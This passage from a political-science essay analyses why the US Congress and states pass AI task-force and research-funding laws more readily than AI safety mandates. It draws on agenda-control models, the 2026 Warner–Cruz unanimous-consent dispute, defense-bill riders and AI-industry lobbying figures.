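| Education | 277 | 18% | 58 | 24% |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 288 | 18% | 31 | 13% |

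Task-force bills outnumbered consumer protection bills, which include most broad duties on developers, by nearly four to one in Congress and about 1.4 to one in the states. Enacted federal laws are also more one-sided than enacted state laws, so at least some of the difference comes from what legislators choose to introduce, rather than from opponents who block mandates later in the process.

The software's categories are rough. Pham and colleagues cite as a task-force bill a Nevada measure whose title refers only to businesses that develop emerging technologies. A bill that regulates companies and also creates a task force can count under both subjects. The researchers also left out about 89 budget bills, where much of the money for capacity building would appear.

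The later article *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) treats the congressional count as a sign of "significant federal interest" in AI task forces. Mayhew's account suggests some caution, because introducing a bill takes a member very little effort. A large number of task-force bills could mean that many members want a task force, or that they want to mention a bill in their newsletters.

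### Do commissions delay action or prepare it?

Brookings reported in August 2025 that 34 states were studying AI, 24 through a new group and 10 through a standing legislative committee. It described some smaller states' bills as primarily symbolic or exploratory because they created task forces or commissions and imposed no rules. But neither Brookings nor Pham and colleagues checked whether anyone acted on these groups' advice.

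A commission can delay action by giving legislators a reason to wait for its report, but it can also prepare action by settling technical questions and finding out what different groups will accept. Both happened in California after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of academics and other experts to study frontier AI. Their final report appeared in June 2025. SB 53, which the legislature passed that September, took up several of its ideas, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The veto and the study delayed regulation by about a year, and the new law was milder than the vetoed bill. But it was binding, and the experts' report gave the governor grounds to sign it.

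In 2023 Connecticut created a working group on AI, which helped produce a detailed bill on high-risk AI, SB 2. Senator James Maroney, who helped lead the group, sponsored the bill, but it failed in 2025 even after the state senate cut it back.

At the federal level, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had more success with a different kind of advice. Congress created the commission in 2018 and wrote many of its recommendations into defense acts, some before its final report appeared in March 2021. The enacted recommendations mostly dealt with how the government organizes, buys and hires for AI. As might be expected from a commission set up to advise on national security and competitiveness, its work led mainly to more capacity building.

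Three cases, all chosen because they are well known, can't show how most commissions turn out. They do suggest that a report is much easier to ignore when no committee chair or governor is waiting for it. Newsom had just rejected one bill and had a political reason to find another he could sign, and Congress already had an annual defense bill to which it could add the commission's proposals.

### Reassurance without resources

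Murray Edelman had a darker view of what legislators gain. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he distinguished between an interest in resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act, and an interest in symbols which suggest that a threat is under control. He used the term quiescence for the absence of political pressure from a group, and argued that symbols alone could produce it. Passages from his 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, that Econlib quotes fill in the steps:

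1. A large, unorganized public feels threatened by some part of the economy but has only vague information about it.
2. The legislature passes a statute that appears to control the threat.
3. The public feels reassured and stops pressing, even if the statute does not deliver what it promised.
4. Small, organized groups continue to follow the details, and they obtain more from the government than they could have without the reassuring law.

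Edelman returned to the idea in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), which gave the example of public utility laws that do little to lower rates. For AI, the theory predicts that legislators will pass prominent laws with weak effects, public demand for regulation will then fade, and AI companies will benefit.

Edelman's account of laws that reassure the public fits most capacity-building laws poorly. He wrote about statutes that promise to restrain business, whereas a law creating a task force promises only a report. He also expected the least significant provisions to receive the most publicity, but most federal AI provisions are in defense acts and few voters hear of them, so they can't reassure the public. SB 53 fits better because it was widely publicized and lets each developer write its own safety framework, though its reporting duty and fines give it some force.

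Demand for stricter laws has not faded either. Pham and colleagues found that the number of bills rose over time on nearly every subject, including consumer protection, while legislators were also introducing hundreds of task-force bills. Edelman's claim was about the public, and bills are only indirect evidence of public opinion, but legislators would probably not write more regulatory bills each year if voters had stopped caring.

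The 2010 Econlib post applied Edelman's theory to Elizabeth Warren's role in a new consumer finance agency. One reader asked why financial interests were fighting her if putting her in charge would be a purely symbolic victory. Organized opposition is decent evidence that a measure or an appointment would change something, but a lack of opposition doesn't show that it would change nothing. The reason universities and AI companies don't fight research grants, for example, is that they like the money.

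### What became of three enacted programs

What happened after the president signed the law is a better test of whether a program is symbolic. Money, staff, deadlines and reports are observable, and three programs that Congress created in 2020 and early 2021 have had several years to produce results.

The research institutes changed how public resources were used without requiring anything of AI companies. NSF has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and they employ researchers and train students who might otherwise have worked on something else.

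The AI in Government Act was implemented less promptly. It gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, to send agencies a memorandum on AI. OMB issued it in March 2024, about two and a half years late. During the delay, this part of the law was close to symbolic because agencies had no instructions to follow. The memorandum then changed what agencies had to do, but only for about a year.

The National AI Advisory Committee, by contrast, published reports steadily, but because its role was only advisory, neither agencies nor Congress had to respond. Of the three programs, it is the hardest to defend against the charge that it was symbolic. Doing so would require tracing particular recommendations to later rules or budgets.

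These results support a common defense of capacity building, that expertise has value whatever the sponsor's motive. Researchers will learn the same things whether a legislator created their program to impress a university in the district or to protect the public. The government also needs people who understand AI models before it can write a sensible testing rule or notice that a company has broken one. Without them, a mandate might itself be symbolic. Whether capacity later leads to mandates is a separate question, which the history of earlier technologies can help answer.

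The sponsor's motive still affects which programs Congress creates and how long they last. A member gets most of the credit for a task force when the bill passes, and has less to gain from checking three years later whether anyone read its report. Programs that bring money to a district are safer, because the recipients will press their representative to renew the funding. This favors research grants over the capacity that regulation would need most, such as government staff who can test a company's model. Those staff serve no particular district, and the companies they evaluate may not object if Congress lets their budget shrink.

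## How does control of the agenda keep safety mandates from a vote?

A bill that most members of Congress support can still fail if nobody schedules a vote on it. Committee chairs and party leaders hold most of the agenda control, which is the power to decide which bills reach a vote and in what form. A sponsor who wants to pass a safety mandate needs their cooperation or a way around them.

### Models of agenda control

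In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied what happens when one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the standard example, officials propose a school budget, and if voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level. Suppose the decisive voter wants to spend $5 million, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and faces a fallback of $2 million. That voter will accept anything up to $8 million, so officials who want a big budget can get $3 million more than the voter prefers. If the fallback were $4 million, they could get only $6 million. The proposer gains power as the fallback gets worse for the voter. In Congress, the fallback is the status quo, the policy that stays in force if no bill passes.

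Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) looks only at voting rules, leaving out chairs and party leaders. Krehbiel places legislators on a line according to the policy each prefers. Because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto, a bill usually needs more than a simple majority. The legislator whose vote completes the necessary coalition is the pivot, and there is one pivot for moves in each direction. If the status quo lies between the two pivots, any change makes one of them worse off, and that pivot and its allies have enough votes to block it. Krehbiel called the range between the pivots the gridlock interval. It explains why policy often does not change even when one party controls both chambers and the presidency.

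In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party in the House works like a cartel, whose leaders and committee chairs keep a bill off the floor if most of their own party would vote against it. To test this, they counted how often a party was "rolled", meaning that a bill passed even though most of the party's members opposed it. Since the 1890s, the majority party's roll rate on final votes has seldom exceeded about 5%, while the minority party's has usually been many times higher.

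Low roll rates don't prove that leaders blocked anything. The median member of the House, with half the members on either side, nearly always belongs to the majority party, so a bill that pleases the median will usually please most of that party too. Krehbiel made this objection in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007). The cartel theory fits the Senate less well because the majority leader there decides which bills to call up but needs 60 votes to get most of them through.

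### A numerical example

This example combines these ideas. AI rules fall on a scale of strictness from 0, meaning no rules, to 100, the strictest conceivable. The status quo is 10. Each senator has a position on the scale and prefers whichever outcome is closer to it. The example leaves out the House and the president's veto.

| Senator | Preferred strictness | Distance from status quo (10) | Distance from a bill at 20 | Distance from a bill at 55 |
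|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | 20 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Lower 60-vote pivot | 35 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Median senator | 55 | 45 | 35 | 0 |
| Upper 60-vote pivot | 75 | 65 | 55 | 20 |

The lower pivot is the most lenient of the 60 strictest senators, so a bill that tightens the rules needs this senator's vote. The upper pivot has the same role for bills that loosen them. The gridlock interval between the two pivots runs from 35 to 75. The status quo is outside this interval, so the Senate has the votes to change it.

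1. Suppose senators can amend the bill freely. Amendments need only a simple majority, so the text moves to 55, the median senator's position.
2. The lower pivot is closer to 55 than to 10 and votes to end debate. The bill passes.
3. The chair can foresee this. For the chair, 55 is much worse than 10, so the chair never schedules the bill.
4. Now suppose the rules bar amendments. The chair offers a bill at 20, which the lower pivot and everyone stricter prefer to 10, and it passes.

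The same senators therefore produce either no law or a weak one, although at least 60 of them would vote for a much stricter bill. Agenda control can also make laws stricter. A chair who preferred a strictness of 80 and could bar amendments would propose a bill just below 60, the strictest the lower pivot would accept, and the law would be stricter than the median senator wanted.

A weak law also lowers the limit on how strict a later law can be. Once the status quo is 20, the lower pivot will reject anything above 50, whereas the limit before was 60. Supporters of strict rules could therefore have a reason to vote against a modest bill if they expect a more sympathetic chair soon, though the old rules would stay in force while they wait.

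Congress can bypass a committee chair. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition. The Senate majority leader can put a bill on the calendar without committee action. Members seldom use these routes against their own party's chairs, which suggests that a chair's power depends partly on colleagues' willingness to let the chair use it. A chair may even take the blame for stopping a bill that others in the party also dislike but would rather not vote against.

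### Why research funding escapes the block

On a similar scale for research funding, current spending is 10, the median senator wants 55, and the chair wants 45. Current spending is 35 away from the chair's preference and 55 is only 10 away, so the chair schedules the bill and has no reason to fear amendments that move it to 55.

A chair gains from a vote only if the chair's position is above 32.5, the midpoint between the status quo and the bill that would emerge from the floor. A chair below that point loses from a vote, so a bill can be blocked even when everyone wants an increase. The chair in the safety example wanted slightly stricter rules than the status quo but still blocked the bill.

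Chairs tend to be above the midpoint on research grants, since the benefits can reach their own states and hardly anyone objects. They also risk less by letting a grant program reach the floor. If it ends up somewhat bigger than they wanted, it funds a few extra grants, whereas a safety bill opened to amendment could become a licensing system.

### Senator Cruz's objection

Under unanimous consent, the senator most opposed to a bill becomes what Krehbiel calls the pivot. A safety mandate can pass this way only if no senator objects.

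On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls, and developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The bill had nearly every element of a safety mandate, though Warner described the request as "pared down as possible".

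Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the request failed. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles most bills on the technology industry. He argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, presented AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating too quickly.

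The complaint about haste has some force. The bill did not yet have a number, and unanimous consent would have passed it without a committee vote or a chance to amend it. But while any senator could have made the objection, only Cruz, as committee chair, could also decline to hold a committee vote on the bill.

His other reasons fit the example reasonably well. Cruz said he shared concerns about AI safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risks, so he seems to want more regulation than the status quo but less than Warner wants. But preemption doesn't fit on a single scale of strictness. A law that sets federal standards and cancels stricter state ones could make the rules tighter in Texas and looser in California. A senator might accept the standards on their own but reject the package, or the reverse, and a one-dimensional model cannot represent those preferences.

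Two other Warner bills passed the Senate that week, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the Internal Revenue Service. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that both went on to the House. The comparison is suggestive because the sponsor and the week were the same, but it can't isolate the effect of a mandate because the bills differed in subject and in how long senators had been able to examine them.

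Senators can also use a unanimous-consent request to take a position. The request either passes the bill or makes an opponent object in public, and both outcomes are useful to the sponsor before an election. Warner made the request just before the Senate left Washington, and Belmore reports that he expected Congress to be away until after the midterms on November 3. Even if the Senate had agreed, the House would not have passed the bill for weeks.

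Cruz had used the same tactic. In 2024, when he was the committee's senior minority member, he asked for unanimous consent to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected. *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release, credited Cruz and blamed Booker in its headline. The bill became law the next year. An objection can therefore be a step in a negotiation, and a request that brings its sponsor publicity may also be a serious attempt to legislate.

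Republicans also considered this route for AI safety. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to request unanimous consent for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control. He thought it was the only feasible idea in the near term.

### Why the chair's own bill stalled

Committee chairs do not block every safety mandate. Cruz was negotiating one himself with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who had cosponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act with him. Thune and Klobuchar had already moved an AI accountability bill through committee in the previous Congress, and aides said the new bill built on it. Because both the committee chair and the majority leader supported it, the new bill had the best possible access to the agenda.

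*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that sources saw the bill as the only one with a chance before 2027 and thought it might appear within a week. Five days later, Thune doubted that it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29, the day of Warner's request, that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Any markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress in January.

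Cruz cited a lack of bipartisan agreement. He had also required such agreement for AI bills in general. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he had considered a July 29 markup but had not formally scheduled it, and that he would include only bills with a real chance of becoming law.

Requiring agreement before a markup is sensible in a chamber that needs 60 votes, but it also protects the chair. In the numerical example, the chair would accept any result below 30 and worries only about what amendments might do. If the chair first settles the text with leading members of both parties, they have a reason to join in defending it against amendments. The requirement could therefore be a way to approximate a take-it-or-leave-it offer in a committee that allows amendments. Cruz's public statements fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the simpler one that he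 wanted a law and didn't have the votes.

Disagreements with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also held up the bill when the three senators were close to proposing a text, according to a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to stop an activity.

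Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. According to Roll Call, she wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Her position helps explain why a deal with Klobuchar alone might not have been enough. Democrats who were not in the talks could still try to amend the bill in committee or deny it 60 votes on the floor.

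The example ignored the veto, which was probably a further obstacle. President Trump opposed congressional restrictions on AI companies and wrote in September that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. If a president will veto a strict bill, the pivotal senator shifts from the most lenient of the strictest 60 to the most lenient of the strictest 67, who may be harder to satisfy. A committee chair who waits for the president's approval also shares control of the agenda with the White House. IAPP reported that the administration's approval was likely to be a final step before Cruz could confidently bring a broad package of AI bills before the committee.

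### Bills with visible support and no vote

Agenda control is hard to prove, because a bill that never gets a vote leaves no record of who would have supported it. The example assumed that the median senator wanted fairly strict rules. If the real median were near the status quo, a safety mandate would fail even if no one kept it from a vote. In September 2026, Roll Call found no AI safety bill with a critical mass of support.

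The Kids Online Safety Act, which would place duties on online platforms used by children, is a rare case where a bill's support is visible before a vote. By June 2026 it had 76 Senate cosponsors, well above the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, but neither a committee nor the full Senate had taken it up in that Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). As Mayhew pointed out, cosponsoring takes little effort, and some of the 76 might have insisted on changes before voting for the bill. Still, a lack of apparent support can't fully explain the delay.

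Its sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had more success in committee with a deepfake bill. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Platforms that failed to make a good-faith effort to remove unauthorized copies could owe up to $750,000 per work. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

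Despite that vote, the bill had some opposition. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, by the lobbying and communications firm Cogent Strategies, noted that Cruz and two other Republicans, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns at the markup. A senator who votes to advance a bill can still object to passing it by unanimous consent. If any one of the three objected, the majority leader would have to spend several days of floor time on the bill, and the Senate also needs that time for nominations and spending bills.

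One chamber's approval of a bill doesn't require the other to vote on it. On January 13, 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue those who make or distribute them. In August, Steptoe still listed the bill as having passed only the Senate.

House leaders have more control over the agenda than Senate leaders because a simple majority can set the terms of debate. For each major bill, the House Rules Committee, which the majority party dominates, writes a rule that lists which amendments members may offer. In 2025 Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, proposed adding limits on AI chip exports to the House defense bill. Their amendment was blocked from a floor vote, according to Mondaq, so it failed without any member having to vote against it.

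Several House AI bills also waited after committee approval. By July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of three bills to tighten controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, with significant bipartisan support. Supporters hoped to advance them further through the Senate's defense bill. On broader safety rules, Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls the House schedule, argued in September that AI companies could regulate themselves. On the day of Warner's request, he promised further deliberation but no legislation. Cox and McCubbins would expect this from a majority party whose members disagree about regulation, but they would expect Johnson to schedule a bill that most Republicans wanted.

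### Why the defense bill carries AI provisions

A bill can become law without its own vote if Congress puts its text into another bill. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson used software to find the text of these "hitchhiker" bills inside enacted laws. Counting hitchhikers as successes made Congress look more productive, less partisan and less dominated by senior members. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. Casas and colleagues attributed much of this to limited floor time and procedures that make separate passage difficult.

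About three-quarters of the enacted federal AI provisions in the Emerging Technology Observatory's count passed as part of the NDAA. When the Senate cleared the fiscal 2026 version in December 2025, the NDAA was about to become law for the 65th consecutive year, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). Few members want to end that run, and voting down the whole bill to stop one AI section would be drastic.

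In the final vote on the 2026 act, members faced something close to Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it offer. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* explains that leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text between themselves, without a formal conference committee. They released the text, which ran to almost 3,100 pages, on December 8. The House passed it two days later, and the Senate passed it on December 17.

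Even Cruz, the chair who could stop an AI safety bill with one objection, could not easily change the defense bill. He and Cantwell both wanted to remove a provision on aviation-safety waivers, a sensitive subject after a midair collision that killed 67 people. They could not, because the House had already approved the text and a change would have delayed final passage, as California Insider's *Senate Passes $900 Billion Defense Bill, Sending It to Trump's Desk* reported.

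A proposal therefore needs the approval of the negotiators, who have good reason to leave out anything that could lose the bill its majority. The armed services committees can write rules for the Pentagon's own use of AI without asking anyone else. To impose a duty on private developers, they would usually consult the leaders of the committee that normally handles the subject, which for AI companies often means Cruz and Cantwell. Capacity-building provisions about defense involve fewer lawmakers.

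The 2026 act is an example of this filter. The Senate's version contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have required major makers of AI chips to fill American orders before selling abroad. It was in a package of noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no equivalent, and the negotiators dropped it. The same filter also kept Congress from removing state constraints. The negotiators left out preemption of state AI laws, MeriTalk reported, although President Trump supported it.

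The provisions that survived were mostly directed at government. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes provisions that require intelligence agencies to track how well their AI models perform on safety, effectiveness and fairness. The agencies must apply similar testing standards when they use publicly available models. Another provision stops them from making vendors alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint. The tests may affect companies that sell to these agencies, but a developer with no government customers has no new duty.

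Senators can use unanimous consent to get provisions into the bill as well as to keep mandates out of law. The Senate's debate on the 2026 bill stalled in September 2025 because senators objected to moving ahead until they had secured votes on their amendments. Senators eventually agreed to allow votes on 17 amendments and approved 48 less controversial ones together by voice vote, according to Roll Call (2025). A senator with a modest AI proposal can trade cooperation for its inclusion in such a package. A senator proposing a mandate can try the same trade, but another senator may threaten to hold up the bill if the mandate is included.

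### The troubled fiscal 2027 bill

Even must-pass bills can get stuck, and the fiscal 2027 NDAA had unusual trouble in both chambers. In the House, 13 Republicans joined Democrats on June 30 to defeat the first rule for debate, 198 to 224. The Republicans wanted a stronger link between the defense bill and the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification bill, MeriTalk reported. In the Senate, a July 14 motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Democrats blocked it to protest the war in Iran.

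House leaders then won a second rule by three votes, and the defense bill passed on July 22 by 216 to 212. Lee (2026) explained in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the rule attached the voting bill to the text before it went to the Senate, where Republican leaders had already said they lacked the votes for it. Legislators have reason to attach contentious proposals to a bill that normally passes, but each one makes passage less certain. The failed rule also shows a limit of Cox and McCubbins's theory, since a narrow majority can lose control of the agenda when a handful of its members vote against its procedures.

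The chip-control bills depended on the defense bill (NDAA). In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's main package of amendments would include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a statement from an advocacy group that supports the bills, they would restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to foreign competitors, require security mechanisms to detect smuggling, and make it harder for China to buy chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. These rules would constrain companies that sell hardware, but not those that build AI models. Their inclusion suggests that the defense bill can carry binding rules when supporters present them as national security measures and the rules target sales to a rival country.

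Senators also tried to use the defense bill to loosen a constraint on AI companies by adding an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the effort had gained importance as the debate over AI safety grew. Antitrust law can make competing companies wary of coordinating, even on security. An amendment from Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, printed in the Congressional Record, dealt with collaboration on AI security risks. An exemption would permit cooperation without requiring it, so companies would have much less reason to resist it than a testing rule.

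By October 15, the Senate had not passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the House-passed bill with the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The delay alone was not alarming, since defense authorization acts have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November. But the chip controls still had to be included in the text the two chambers agreed on, and negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier.

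## Who organizes for and against AI safety mandates?

Agenda control explains how one senator could block an AI safety bill, as Cruz did with Warner's, but not which groups wanted such a bill stopped or passed. AI developers are few and have a lot to lose from a safety mandate, while the people it would protect are numerous and mostly unaware of it. The evidence indicates that organized interests are much better at stopping legislation than at passing it, which helps whichever side prefers the status quo. It does not establish that industry money decides the outcome.

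### Small groups with large stakes

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why people with a shared interest often fail to organize. If a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group gains, including those who contributed nothing, so each person does better by letting others pay. A member will pay for the campaign alone only if *F* × *V* > *C*, where *V* is the campaign's value to the group, *F* is the member's share of that value and *C* is the campaign's cost.

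Suppose a licensing rule would cost AI developers $2 billion and would be worth a total of $10 billion to 250 million adults. Either side can spend $50 million on a campaign that shifts the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points.

1. The campaign against the rule is worth $200 million to the developers (10% of $2 billion). If there are five equal firms, each gains $40 million, so none would pay the whole $50 million, but they can easily agree to split it.
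2. If one firm bears half the cost of the rule, its share is $100 million. It will pay for the campaign alone, and the other four benefit for free.
3. The campaign for the rule is worth $1 billion to the public, 20 times what it costs. But that is only $4 per person, and one person's donation makes no noticeable difference.

Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem with selective incentives, which are benefits reserved for members, such as a trade magazine or cheap insurance. Large companies have a further advantage because they already employ lobbyists for other purposes.

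The theory underestimates how often people organize for causes that bring them little personal gain. Jack Walker, who surveyed American interest groups in the early 1980s, found that foundations, governments and wealthy individuals had helped many citizen groups get started. AI safety groups fit Walker's account well. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI oversight, had raised $80 million by its own count, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* records that Anthropic's chief executive and other employees gave about $3.2 million more to the group's political committees. A rich donor can do for a large group what the dominant firm does for its industry in the example. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, which may not want quite the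 same rules as the public.

### Who pays and who benefits

James Q. Wilson used a similar idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) to distinguish four types of politics. The type depends on whether people perceive a policy's benefits as falling on a small group or spread widely, and on whether they perceive its costs as falling on a small group or spread widely.

- In client politics, a small group benefits and everyone pays a little. The group lobbies and hardly anyone resists.
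- In interest-group politics, a small group benefits at the expense of another, and both fight.
- In majoritarian politics, most people benefit and most people pay, so the result depends on general opinion more than on lobbying.
- In entrepreneurial politics, most people benefit and a small group pays. The payers have every reason to resist, so the policy needs an entrepreneur, such as a senator or campaigner, who can rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster.

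| Measure | Who benefits | Who pays | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research grant | Universities and their researchers | Taxpayers | Client |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Anyone whose image could be abused | Scattered offenders, and platforms to a small extent | Mostly majoritarian |
| Licensing rule for frontier AI | The general public | A handful of developers | Entrepreneurial |
| Liability rule for AI harms | Injured people and the lawyers who represent them | Developers and their insurers | Interest-group |

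The research grant is the easiest measure to classify. Some other capacity-building bills have even fewer opponents. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* describes a House-passed bill that directs NIST to prepare resources for small businesses that want to use AI, along with two similar bills. It attributes their bipartisan support to their avoidance of hard questions such as liability.

The deepfake ban is harder to classify. Its main costs fall on people who publish abusive images, and they are not going to lobby in Washington. Platforms have to build a removal system, which would point toward entrepreneurial politics if the system were expensive. But it costs little compared with what large platforms already spend on removing content, and opposing the ban would make them look terrible. Smaller websites and free-speech groups have more reason to object.

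A liability rule would have an organized supporter that a licensing rule lacks, because trial lawyers know they would bring the cases and already have a strong lobby. The people the rule would compensate are widely spread, and most don't know yet that an AI system will injure them. Developers have more to fear from open-ended liability than from a small fixed fee.

The licensing rule could also shift to another of Wilson's types. If only the largest companies can afford to comply, the license protects them from competitors, and the public pays higher prices. That would be closer to client politics, although supporters would still describe the rule as protecting everyone. Wilson's scheme depends on how people see costs and benefits, so lobbyists spend much of their effort trying to change which type a bill appears to be.

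### How far money predicts success

Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues tested the effect of lobbying resources in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Studies of famous bills exaggerate how often lobbying leads to conflict and change, so the researchers chose issues by sampling lobbyists. They drew a random sample from federal disclosure reports, weighted toward the more active organizations, and asked each lobbyist about their most recent issue, which produced 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides on each issue, measured their resources, and followed the issues for about four years, from the end of the Clinton administration into the Bush administration.

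On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed by the end. When it did change, the change was more often large than small. The side with larger lobbying budgets or campaign contributions won only about half the time. Having senior government officials as allies helped considerably more than having more money.

One reason is that rich and poor organizations often work on the same side. A drug company and a patients' group may both want a treatment covered, for example. A well-funded campaign also tends to draw well-funded opposition. And existing policy reflects earlier contests, so wealthy groups may have won most of what they wanted before the study began.

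The last reason matters for AI, though it works differently there. AI developers face almost no federal rules, mostly because the technology arrived before the rules did, not because developers won an earlier political fight. They still have the defender's advantage, because a safety mandate requires changing the law and they only have to block that change.

The study is a limited guide to the present because it ended before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which led to much more outside spending in elections. Its sample also could not include proposals that nobody made because they seemed hopeless. If money works mainly by keeping ideas off the agenda, the study would miss most of money's effect.

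In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists achieve the most by helping legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about more issues than they have time and staff for. Lobbyists can give them research, draft text, speeches and vote counts, which makes it easier to work on one of those issues. An opponent would have no use for this help. The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which makes little sense if their purpose is to change minds or buy votes.

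The subsidy should be unusually valuable for AI because few congressional offices have staff who understand how developers train and test models. It should also favor companies, which have the most experts. But a subsidy works only if an ally has a use for it, and a committee chair who wants to stop a bill needs hardly any help, unlike a senator who wants to write one.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) links business influence to public attention. Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention. Politicians then defer to business expertise, and the rules are worked out in committees and informal negotiations. When public attention rises, politicians can win or lose votes over the issue, so business expertise and access matter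 less. Culpepper's theory implies that AI companies should do best on technical provisions that few voters follow, and worse on anything that becomes a campaign issue.

### What AI developers spend on lobbying

The leading AI developers have quickly increased their federal lobbying from a low base. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled, which implies that each spent a little over $1.1 million in the first half of 2025. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that their combined total for the second quarter of 2026, $3.17 million, was a record, and that Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom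 in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another spike in the third quarter, as politicians in both parties criticized the industry.

Older technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, both roughly the same as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other large technology company. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts first-quarter spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

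These totals overstate lobbying on AI because they cover every subject a company lobbies on, including privacy and children's safety in Meta's case. They also do not show what each company asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI have often wanted different things from Congress, so their combined spending does not measure opposition to safety mandates.

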